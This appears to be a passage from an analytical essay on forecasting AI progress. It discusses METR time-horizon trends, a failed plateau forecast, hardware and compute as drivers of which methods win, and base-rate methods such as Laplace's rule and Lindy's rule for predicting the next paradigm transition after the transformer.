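The pace may have changed again since late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the speedup.

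Published index scores also show faster progress. Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and 22 a year from then until June 2026. The overall record sped up less, from 15 points a year to 18, so Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Outsiders cannot check the explanation because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

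### A forecast made as reasoning models arrived

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year over the whole period, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To test what a forecaster would have missed, Anson Ho and his colleagues cut the data off in autumn 2024, extended the trend and compared it with the following year's models. They chose that date deliberately, as the worst possible moment to extrapolate. The forecast was slightly too low, and every model that set a record after the cutoff was a reasoning model.

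Published scores allow a rough estimate of how much the miss could matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024 and GPT-5 scored 2.65 in August 2025. A forecaster who assumed growth of 0.55 units a year from the first score would have predicted 2.43 for the second, 0.22 units too low. A forecaster who assumed the slower rate from before the April 2024 break would have predicted 2.21, which is 0.44 units too low, or about 15 months of progress at that rate.

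Ho and colleagues also estimate that each extra unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by about 40. On that conversion, the two misses correspond to forecast horizons that were too short by factors of 2.3 and 5. A small error on the index can therefore mean a large error in the length of tasks that models can do.

An automatic alarm would have been of limited help. In simulations, the researchers' method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months under realistic conditions, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. On the real data, it found a 1.95× speedup, just under the 2× threshold the researchers had set.

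### The plateau forecast

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fitted a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025, and split the horizon h into two parts:

**h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)**

Here b is the base model's ability and r is the quality of its reasoning, which counts as zero for a model without reasoning training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. If a base model has a horizon of 10 minutes and γ₂ × r is 15, reasoning raises the horizon to 160 minutes.

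Base ability (b) and reasoning (r) each follow an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first, is steepest at its midpoint and then levels off. Ge and colleagues estimated that base ability passed its midpoint in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its midpoint in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattened.

The researchers also proved that a product of several S-curves, spaced out in time, grows roughly exponentially until the last curve passes its midpoint, so a smooth past trend is no evidence that another driver of progress will arrive.

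As a simpler check, the paper fitted one S-curve to the whole series and found its midpoint in June 2025. The best horizons around that date were about 100 minutes on the paper's task set, and an S-curve is at half its ceiling at the midpoint, so the ceiling would be near 200 minutes. METR had already published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. The interval for that estimate ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so by itself it did not rule out the ceiling.

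The next releases fit the forecast less well. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander puts the paper first in a list of S-curves that forecasters saw too early, because the next model released broke away from the predicted curve. By May, METR was warning about measurements above 16 hours, almost five times the single curve's ceiling.

The two-part forecast was also too low. It followed METR's older trend, which implied a horizon of only about six hours by July. Neither the index nor METR's November update shows any sign of a plateau after June.

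### Why the ceiling was so hard to estimate

The early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential. Suppose three models, released at equal intervals, have horizons of 25, 50 and 100 minutes. An S-curve through those points has no ceiling at all, since the growth is exactly exponential. If the third measurement is slightly lower, the fitted ceiling changes enormously:

| Third measurement | Fitted ceiling |
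|---|---|
| 100 minutes | None |
| 98 minutes | 1,250 minutes |
| 95 minutes | 500 minutes |
| 90 minutes | 250 minutes |

METR's real measurements are far less precise than this. The confidence interval for GPT-5's time horizon runs from about half the estimate to more than double it. METR gives the same reason for not using S-curves in its own forecasts.

The fitting method also mattered. For the single curve, Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a 10% error on a 170-minute horizon counts 46 times as much as a 50% error on a 5-minute one. The last few models therefore determined the curve's shape, and over a few months an exponential is hard to distinguish from a straight line. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that comparing errors between such different fits was unfair and that they had tested their curves only on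 the data used to fit them. They also acknowledged that continued exponential growth was plausible.

The failed forecast is strong evidence against the estimated dates and ceilings, but weak evidence against the idea that each driver follows an S-curve. Reasoning could still level off later than they expected. Their claim that growth would end without another breakthrough is also untested, because gains from reinforcement learning have not yet run out and research done by AI may already be adding to them.

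## Hardware as a cause of which methods win

Every transition described so far happened while computing power was getting cheaper and developers were using more of it. Hardware may therefore help explain which methods won and why the trends continued after each change.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Good ideas can also lose because the available chips and software don't suit them.

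Hooker's main example is the neural network. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, dates from the 1960s, and by 1989 researchers had combined it with convolutional networks. Yet most of the field did not take deep networks seriously until the 2010s. Hooker attributes much of the delay to the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in ordinary computers. A CPU can run almost any program, but it fetches numbers from memory through one narrow channel, and training a network with many layers required moving more data than that channel could handle.

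Chip makers had little reason to build specialised chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, so the next general-purpose chip would soon overtake a specialised one. Engineers did build some parallel computers in the 1980s, but mostly for programs that reasoned with logical rules, then the dominant approach to AI.

Neural networks had no suitable chips until the 2000s, when researchers began to train them on GPUs. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

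### Why GPUs suit some methods

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. To multiply two tables of numbers, A and B, a computer works out each entry of the result as

**Cᵢⱼ = Σₖ Aᵢₖ Bₖⱼ**

When a GPU multiplies two matrices, it can use thousands of small arithmetic units to compute many entries of the result at once, because no entry depends on any other. Matrix multiplication also does a lot of arithmetic for each number the chip reads from memory. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications on two million numbers, or 500 per number. Multiplying one such matrix by a single list of 1,000 numbers takes only about one per number, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) specialise in large matrix multiplications even more than GPUs do.

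A convolutional layer fits this pattern. Suppose it applies 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, at 3,025 places in an image. The computer can put the image patches in one matrix and the filters in another, and get all the results from one matrix multiplication of about 105 million steps. Attention fits too, since for a text of 1,000 tokens, one multiplication of the queries by the keys gives a million scores.

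Other methods use these chips less well. An LSTM can process many texts at once, but it has to go through each one in order. In alpha-beta search, the result for one position determines which position the program examines next, so less of the work can run in parallel.

Hooker's example of a method that hardware may have held back is the capsule network, a 2017 image-recognition design meant to correct weaknesses of convolutional networks. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. She worries that slow training discourages researchers from finding out whether capsule networks are better, though she does not claim that they are.

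Chip designers also optimise for methods that already have customers, because a new chip is a large investment. Hooker reports that a chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and pays off only if people need it for more than three years. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) makes the same point about hardware in general, and recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available.

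Dotan and Milli (2020) argue in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that success reinforces itself in other ways. As deep learning spread, companies wrote software that made it easier to use, and researchers increasingly compared methods on large datasets with plenty of compute, where deep learning does best. Today's methods therefore suit today's chips partly because they succeeded, which makes that fit weaker evidence about why they originally won.

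### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more and more compute have won by a large margin. In his account, researchers tend to build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a breakthrough eventually comes from scaling up search or learning, the two methods he thinks can use any amount of compute.

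Sutton's examples include the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching very deeply, and the Go programs that came 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton thinks researchers keep making the mistake of building in human knowledge because they plan as if compute were fixed, when it becomes far cheaper over a period slightly longer than a typical project.

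Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" and Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" both attribute much of a method's success to computing rather than to the cleverness of the idea, but they differ over what that success proves. Sutton argues that deep learning won because it keeps improving with more compute, which makes it the better method in the long run. Hooker argues that it may only have been the better method on the chips available, and that a rival that would have scaled just as well on different chips could have lost without anyone noticing.

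Sutton treats compute as one quantity that any general method can use, but his own chess example complicates this, because he notes that the winning program ran on special hardware. A chip built to search chess positions doesn't help train a neural network. Hooker grants, though, that her claim is hard to test, since nobody can rerun history with different chips.

A forecaster who follows Sutton mainly needs to know how much compute there will be. One who follows Hooker also has to ask whether the next method will run well on existing chips. If it doesn't, the transition to it could take years because it would need new chips.

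### Compute growth before and after 2012

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that the compute used in notable training runs doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly Moore's law, and every 3.4 months after that. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found a smaller but still large change using data on 123 systems. The last row of the table comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

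| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1959 to 2012 | about 2 years | 1.4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1952 to 2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| OpenAI | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, excluding the largest models | 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest models only | 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
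| Epoch AI, leading language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

Sevilla and colleagues think the 3.4-month doubling time is too short because it mixes a group of unusually large models with the rest. In late 2015 companies began to train a few models, starting with AlphaGo, that used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the existing trend predicted. Over about the same years as OpenAI's analysis, they find a doubling time of 3.7 months for all models and 4.5 months without the largest ones. However, they are not confident that the two groups are separate.

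"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" dates the start of faster growth in training compute to about 2010, though its results barely differ if 2012 is used instead. It finds no jump in compute at the transition like the one AlexNet produced in ImageNet results.

OpenAI attributes the faster growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them, with better chips playing a smaller part. Few researchers used GPUs before 2012. Most of the large results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and those from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. Larger runs were of little use until researchers learned to train on much bigger batches of examples and to generate training data in parallel, as AlphaGo Zero did.

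Spending still accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, and cheaper computing accounts for the other quarter. According to Epoch AI, training costs rise 3.5× a year and the computing power that a dollar buys rises 1.49× a year. Together these give 5.2× a year, close to the observed 5×.

Sutton's explanation, the falling price of compute, therefore fits the decades before 2012 better than the years since. Compute helped deep learning win. Because deep learning worked, companies then spent more on compute, which made it grow nearly four times as fast as before.

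### How much compute and researchers each contribute

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to measure how much of AI's progress comes from compute. They built an index from 8,858 task-dataset pairs on the website Papers With Code. For each day, they averaged the percentage improvements over earlier records, giving more weight to benchmarks with many entries. They then multiplied this average by the number of new records and divided by the number of benchmarks added over the past year. The index compounds these daily gains, as a stock index does, and new benchmarks keep it from reaching a ceiling.

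They then explain progress with a formula that economists use for the output of a factory or a country:

**Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)**

Y is the output, K is the computing power of all computers in use in the United States, L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts working there, and A is productivity. In a competitive market, the exponent on labour should equal workers' share of an industry's income. That share is about 80% in American research and development firms, so Douglas and Verstyuk set the exponents at 0.8 for researchers and 0.2 for compute. They did not adjust these numbers to fit the record of AI progress.

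With these exponents, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 74%, while doubling compute raises it by only 15%. But compute has grown much faster than the number of researchers. If compute doubles every two years and the number of researchers stays the same, output doubles every ten years, which is about how fast AI papers and patents have grown. The number of researchers would have to grow by 9% a year to have the same effect. Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that Moore's law was the dominant factor in past progress, even though researchers have the larger exponent, 0.8.

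The formula does worse on benchmarks, where the index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years instead of every ten. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI has been taking a growing share of all computing, which their measure of compute misses. Nvidia, the main GPU maker, had revenue equal to 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. If compute (K) doubles every 5.7 months, as training compute did, it alone doubles output every 2.4 years, close to the index's rate.

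That match is encouraging but weak evidence, because it relies on a measure of compute chosen after the original one had fallen short. Also, many pairs of exponents can fit the data when all the series grow exponentially. And payroll data show what firms pay for, which may differ from what AI progress depends on.

### A common cause behind the transitions

Suppose the aggregate trend survived six past transitions. If these were independent tests, they would be fairly good evidence about the next one. But if the trend survived each time because compute kept growing, they are more like one test repeated under the same conditions, and a forecaster can learn little from them about what would happen if compute stopped growing.

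OpenAI found that the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed, had little effect on the growth of training compute. Douglas and Verstyuk also find that those years do not deviate noticeably from their model. The record therefore contains no long pause in compute to compare with the periods of growth.

Growth in the training compute of the largest models came closest to pausing between 2017 and 2020. According to a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov that Sevilla and colleagues cite, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest run three years earlier. Language modelling moved to transformers and pretraining in those years, and its progress did not suffer. But this is a poor test of what happens when compute stops growing, because AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its time, and training compute in language modelling alone was doubling about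 every five months.

A slowdown in compute could also make the next method harder to find, because many innovations help only a little or even hurt in small training runs (Davidson, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

A forecaster can allow for this by making two forecasts, one in which compute keeps growing at its recent pace and one in which it does not. Suppose a trend has a 90% chance of surviving a transition in the first case and a 50% chance in the second. If the forecaster thinks the growth is 60% likely to continue, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. Past transitions help to estimate the 90%, but they are almost no help in estimating the 50%.

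### Winners that hardware fit does not explain

Hardware fit explains the first transition, to deep learning, better than the later ones. But Sevilla and colleagues point out that researchers had also trained support vector machines, a leading rival method, on GPUs by 2008. Neural networks gained more from additional data and compute than support vector machines did, which is closer to Sutton's argument than to Hooker's.

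The transformer suits GPUs better than the LSTM does, but it would probably have won anyway. Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves that give it a 62-fold advantage over the LSTM at 10¹⁸ operations, without counting any gain from running operations in parallel.

Hardware fit mattered even less in the shift to pretraining. ELMo, an early pretrained system, still used LSTMs. A good idea can sometimes be adapted to the available chips, as in chess, where Stockfish's small neural network runs on an ordinary CPU.

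Few of the methods behind these transitions needed enormous compute at the start. OpenAI estimated that training the original transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is about 10²⁰ operations. That was only 15 times the roughly 0.006 that AlexNet had used almost five years earlier, whereas compute doubling every 5.7 months would have grown about a thousandfold in that time. The first neural translation network with attention used 0.018 petaflop/s-days. Growth in compute mattered more for later progress with these methods than for their invention.

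### The limits of scaling

Hooker has since argued against relying on ever larger models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), she examined rules that single out models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and asked whether bigger is always better. In her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, because small models now regularly beat much larger ones. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* gives two of her examples. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many weights.

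These comparisons are weaker evidence about compute than they look. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of training text, so a small model trained on far more text can use nearly as much compute as a large one. Newer small models also benefit from better data and methods. The comparisons show that the number of weights is a poor guide to quality, but they don't show that extra compute has stopped helping.

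Other evidence supports part of Hooker's case. Lourie, Hu and Cho, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that performance on specific tasks improved predictably with scale only 39% of the time. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspected that it lacked its rivals' improvements in method. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues more generally that getting a better model is not always as simple as making it bigger and using more compute.

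However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that adding compute has still improved performance by a predictable amount across six orders of magnitude of model size. It cautions that this observed regularity could break down and that better scores may not bring matching economic returns. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though its improvements were in line with the scaling laws.

Chips designed for transformers could now be delaying a better method. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests one candidate, text diffusion, which starts from noise and refines a whole passage at once, and which may lack efficient hardware. This conjecture is as hard to test as Hooker's claims about the past. Compute growth may also slow, which would threaten the trend more directly.

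Epoch AI estimates that training runs for leading language models have become 1.4× longer each year since 2020, and that they will reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If only training time stopped growing, training compute would grow about 3.6× a year instead of 5×. The leading laboratories have also been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI thinks this could end within a few years as they take up most of the supply, since the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5× a year.

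With an exponent of 0.2, compute's contribution to output doubles roughly every 2.2 years when compute grows 5× a year, and every 3.8 years when it grows 2.5× a year. Progress would slow considerably but would not stop, unless better methods also became harder to find at a smaller scale.

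## Counting and dating the transitions

To estimate when the next driver transition will come, a forecaster must first count the past ones. The count since 2012 can range from zero to six, depending on what qualifies as a transition.

### Four lists

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, lists six landmark discoveries that led to today's large language models. He thinks of AI methods as a family tree and includes a discovery if current chatbots descend from it.

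Jack Morris counts four breakthroughs in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025), each of which gave researchers a new source of data. AlexNet made full use of ImageNet's labelled photographs, and transformers did the same with web text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, drew on human preferences. Reasoning models learn from verifiers, such as calculators and compilers, which can check answers automatically.

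Dhar borrows the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's idea that a research field is organised around exemplars, or model solutions that show researchers how to set up new problems. A paradigm shift happens when the exemplar changes. In AI, the exemplar changed from if-then rules to relationships learned from labelled data, then to deep networks, then to large pretrained models.

The fourth list comes from word counts. Hao (2019) tracked the words in abstracts of AI papers from 1993 to November 2018 for the MIT Technology Review article *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*. Words like "logic" and "rule" declined most, and words like "data" and "network" grew most. She found three shifts in what researchers wrote about, and she also named a leading technique for each decade of the longer history.

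| Change | Alexander | Morris | Dhar | Hao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neural networks | 1950s | | | late 1950s |
| Multi-layer networks | 1967 | | | |
| Rules written by experts | | | late 1960s | 1970s and 1980s |
| Learning from data | | | late 1980s | late 1990s |
| Deep learning | 2010 | 2012 | no exact date | early 2010s |
| Reinforcement learning | | | | mid-2010s |
| Transformers and large language models | 2017 | 2017 | GPT-3 | |
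| Human feedback | 2022 | 2022 | | |
| Reasoning | 2024 | 2024 | | |

Deep learning is the only change on all four lists. The lists disagree partly because they were written at different times. Hao's data end 17 months after the transformer paper, and Dhar wrote a year before the first reasoning models.

The rest of the difference comes from the rules for what each list includes. Alexander lists nothing between 1967 and 2010, but Hao fills those decades with symbolic methods, expert systems, Bayesian networks and support vector machines. All of these led the field for a while, but chatbots did not develop from any of them. A method could therefore dominate AI for ten years, fall out of use and never appear on a list like Alexander's.

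Other rules give even shorter lists. Cristianini's *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence* also looks for exemplars, but takes them from the papers of the longest-running AI conference. The latest shift it finds is the rise of data-driven machine learning as a whole, so deep learning and transformers don't count separately. TheSequence's *The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning* (2026) reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, divides the period since 2012 into an age of research until 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and now research again "with big computers". He places both boundaries where the limit on progress switched between ideas and compute, and defines neither by a new method.

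### The view that nothing changed sharply

Some researchers think the past decade had no sharp transition. In their view, progress came from many small improvements, and even the transformer was a collection of them. Attention was already three years old when the transformer paper combined it with several other ideas, such as running many attention calculations side by side.

A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible supports the view that progress comes from many small improvements. Contestants cut the training time 15-fold with 21 separate changes to almost every part of the system, an average speedup of about 14% per change. But the contest started from a transformer, so it shows how progress happens between transitions and can't show whether the switch to transformers was itself a transition.

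Better evidence comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who traced 72% of the gains in their reconstruction (on a logarithmic scale) to the single change from LSTMs to transformers. Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, described a similar pattern in a podcast interview with Potts (2022). While preparing a talk on what had changed about transformers in five years, Rush concluded that nothing important had changed in their core structure and that the innovations were in datasets, pretraining and extensions. This looks like one big change in architecture followed by a lot of refinement.

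Morris has a different reason for doubting the importance of architectures. He suspects that without the transformer, researchers would have found another way to learn from the web's text. He cites a team that spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, a newer relative of the recurrent network, until it roughly matched a transformer trained on the same data. This is fair evidence that the transformer was replaceable in principle, but it doesn't show that the LSTMs of 2017 could have replaced it. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, LSTMs needed far more compute than transformers.

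### Which date to use

Even when two people agree that something was a transition, they can date it differently. Three reasonable criteria are the first publication, the first clear win on a benchmark, and the point at which most leading systems use the method. For attention and the transformer they give these dates:

| Criterion | Attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| First publication | 2014 | June 2017 |
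| First clear win | 2016, in translation | June 2017 in translation, 2018 in question answering |
| Majority use | after 2016, in translation | by mid-2020, in language modelling |

The mid-2020 date is an upper limit. *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), a Metaculus question about December 2025, opened that July, and the word "still" shows that forecasters already took the transformer's lead for granted. Alexander adds a fourth possible date, 2022, when ChatGPT became the first transformer-based product to succeed commercially.

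A transition's publication date is the easiest to look up but the hardest to recognise at the time. According to Chicago Booth's *Can AI Map Wall Street's Genome?*, the transformer paper looked like a technical advance on one engineering problem, and its authors listed their names in random order instead of competing for first place. Rush remembers that its value for translation was immediately obvious, but says he couldn't have foreseen its importance for the rest of machine learning. A list of transitions by publication date will therefore nearly always be incomplete for recent years, because nobody yet knows which recent papers belong on it.

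The criterion also has to match the forecast. Counting publications gives a forecast of the next important publication, but a new method may take years to become the main source of gains. Alexander expects this delay to be shorter next time, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and the laboratories now have the compute. Rush thinks developers will avoid major changes even if a better architecture exists, because training a very large model means planning years ahead. Both arguments are plausible, and Rush's probably matters more for a method that needs new software or chips.

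### From a count to a probability

Four transitions in 14 years is an average of one every three and a half years. Four events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, so any estimate of the chance of another transition in the next few years has to allow for the true rate being higher or lower.

The textbook tool is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at (S + 1) ÷ (N + 2) after S successes in N trials. It breaks down for events in continuous time, because the answer depends on what counts as a trial. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. The chance of another quiet decade is 67% if a trial is a decade, but 52% if a trial is a year.

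The solution is to work with a rate, λ, the average number of transitions a year. Suppose transitions arrive independently and λ never changes. The probability of seeing n of them in T years is then proportional to λⁿe^(−λT). The Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption for an unknown rate, gives each value of λ a weight of 1 ÷ √λ. Multiplying the two gives the weight of each λ after seeing the record:

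**weight of λ ∝ λ^(n − ½) × e^(−λT)**

For a given λ, the chance of no transition in the next t years is e^(−λt). Averaging that over all values of λ, with these weights, and subtracting the result from 1 gives

**P(at least one in t years) = 1 − (T ÷ (T + t))^(n + ½)**

With T = 14, for the years from 2012 to 2026:

| Transitions counted | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
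| 2 | 16% | 38% | 53% |
| 4 | 27% | 58% | 75% |
| 6 | 36% | 72% | 86% |

Dhar lists two transitions in this period, if the deep learning transition begins in 2012, and Morris lists four. Counting image recognition, translation, games, the transformer, pretraining and reasoning separately gives six. That count is hard to defend for AI as a whole, because the first three are largely deep learning reaching different fields in different years.

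### Starting the clock at a transition

The table contains an error that is easy to make. The 14 years begin in 2012 because AlexNet won ImageNet that year, so the period was certain to contain at least one transition. An event that had to be there carries no information about the rate. Sevilla and Erdil recommend leaving it out, which lowers n by one:

| Transitions counted | Three-year chance, counting AlexNet | Without AlexNet |
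|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 25% |
| 4 | 58% | 49% |
| 6 | 72% | 66% |

The correction matters most for short lists. For Morris's list, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives 54% instead of 49% because it adds one imaginary event to the count, while the Jeffreys prior in effect adds half of one. They warn that the imaginary event makes their rule too aggressive when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

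The assumption of a constant rate is a bigger problem. Alexander's list gives a 20% chance of a transition within three years if counting starts in 1967 and 45% if it starts in 2010, excluding the starting event in both cases. If the rate had been constant, the two estimates would probably be closer. The earlier start includes the 43 years without an entry, and how empty those years look depends on his rule for what to include.

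Alexander expects new paradigms to come faster. Ideas get harder to find as a field matures, but he thinks growing numbers of researchers have roughly offset this in the past, and the number of AI researchers is now growing unusually fast, with AI systems beginning to help. Rush's point about cautious developers is a reason to doubt this, as is his version of the hardware lottery, in which chips built for the transformer make alternatives harder to explore.

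### A forecast made by counting

Hao's 2019 forecast tests this kind of reasoning. In her list, the leading technique changed about once a decade, and Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist she interviewed, said the 2020s should be no different. She concluded that the era of deep learning might soon end.

The deep learning era hadn't ended by December 2026. If we read her list as five changes in the 60 years before 2019, the formula gives about a 50% chance of another by now, so deep learning's survival is very weak evidence against a constant rate of change. It does count against a regular schedule of one technique per decade, which is how Domingos seems to have read the record.

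The word counts were a better guide than the forecast. Reinforcement learning was the third rising trend Hao found, and five years later it became a main source of gains in language models, within deep learning rather than as a replacement for it.

### Lindy's rule

Lindy's rule needs only the age of the current method. Suppose a method will lead for L years in total, and a forecaster comes across it at a random moment in that time, when it is a years old. The fraction of its life already over, a ÷ L, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The method lasts more than t further years if L is greater than a + t, which means that a ÷ L is less than a ÷ (a + t). The probability of that is

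**P(lasts t more years) = a ÷ (a + t)**

If a method has lasted a years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is t ÷ (a + t). This reaches 25% when t is a third of a and 50% when t equals a, so the median forecast is that the method will last another a years.

| Time until a change as large as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
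| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |

The 25% and 50% columns reproduce Alexander's figures, except that he rounds 5.3 to five. The 75% column comes from the same formula. He points out that halving the median does not give the 25% point. For the transformer, half the median is 4.5 years, and the chance of a change by then is a third.

The 25% point depends heavily on the date from which the transformer's age is counted. It falls from three years to about two if the count starts in mid-2020, when the transformer certainly led language modelling, and to a little over one year if it starts with ChatGPT's release.

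Lindy's rule is closely related to the rate calculation. For something that has not happened in T years, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a chance of T ÷ (T + t) that it won't happen in the next t years, which is Lindy's rule with T in place of a. The Jeffreys prior gives the square root of that fraction. After nine years without a change comparable to the transformer, the chance of one within the next three years is 25% by the first formula and 13% with the Jeffreys prior, a difference due entirely to the prior.

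*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* disputes the derivation of Lindy's rule. It accepts that a random moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in a thing's life, but only while the observer doesn't know the thing's age. Someone who learns that a stranger is 95 no longer thinks the stranger is equally likely to be near the start of life or near the end. Lindy's rule can be applied only once the age is known, and the random-moment argument no longer supports it then.

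This is correct, so the rule needs some assumption about how long such things usually last. The philosopher Toby Ord defends the rule on those terms in *The Lindy Effect*, concluding that it can be a good starting estimate for someone with little information, and perhaps the best one if the current age is the only relevant fact. Forecasters know other relevant facts about the transformer, including how much laboratories have invested in it and which rivals exist.

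### Testing both methods

Morris's list allows a small test in which a forecaster, at the start of each year from 2013 to 2024, knows only the transitions so far and estimates the chance of another within three years. After AlexNet in 2012, the list has transitions in 2017, 2022 and 2024. The table shows every other year, gives ages in whole years and leaves AlexNet out of the count.

| Start of | Constant rate | Lindy's rule | Transition within three years? |
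|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 50% | 75% | No |
| 2015 | 29% | 50% | Yes |
| 2017 | 21% | 38% | Yes |
| 2019 | 41% | 60% | No |
| 2021 | 35% | 43% | Yes |
| 2023 | 45% | 75% | Yes |

Eight of the 12 years (67%) were followed by a transition within three years. The constant-rate forecasts averaged 37% and Lindy's rule averaged 55%, so both were too low. Their timing was also poor. A standard score for such forecasts is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a transition as 1 and none as 0, so lower is better. The constant rate scored 0.36 and Lindy's rule 0.33, while forecasting 50% every year would have scored 0.25.

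This is because both methods lower the chance of a transition the longer none occurs. The first two gaps on the list were each five years long, so the forecasts were lowest just before the transformer and just before human feedback. With only three transitions and overlapping periods, there is too little evidence to show that either method is worse than guessing. The list was also written in 2025, and a forecaster in 2018 might not yet have counted the transformer.

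*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* tests the rule on the wheeled huts from which people once entered the sea. The essay finds that doubling the huts' current age gave an acceptable end date for only about a quarter of their history, and concludes that the rule was usually wrong. But any technology would produce much the same result, because doubling its age gives too early an end date in the first half of its life and too late a date in the second half. The test therefore can't distinguish technologies that fit the rule from those that don't.

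The transformer gives a more useful check. It was about three years old when the Metaculus question opened in July 2020, and Lindy's rule gave it a 37% chance of still leading in December 2025, which it did. The community forecast displayed for that question is 90%.

### The transformer wager

Rush made a public bet about the same thing with Jonathan Frankle, an AI researcher. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market that copies the bet, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still has the best results on most language benchmarks at the start of 2027, and Rush wins if none does.

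Rush took his side of the bet because S4, a state-space model, was doing well on some tests, and because he wanted to be optimistic about researchers' ability to find something new. By October 2022 he already expected to lose. Lindy's rule then gave the transformer a 56% chance of lasting until the deadline.

With less than a month to go, Frankle is almost certain to win. TheSequence noted in July 2026 that nearly every leading model still contains a transformer. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* gives a 98% chance, though with only 20 forecasters. The Manifold market, which uses play money, gives 64%.

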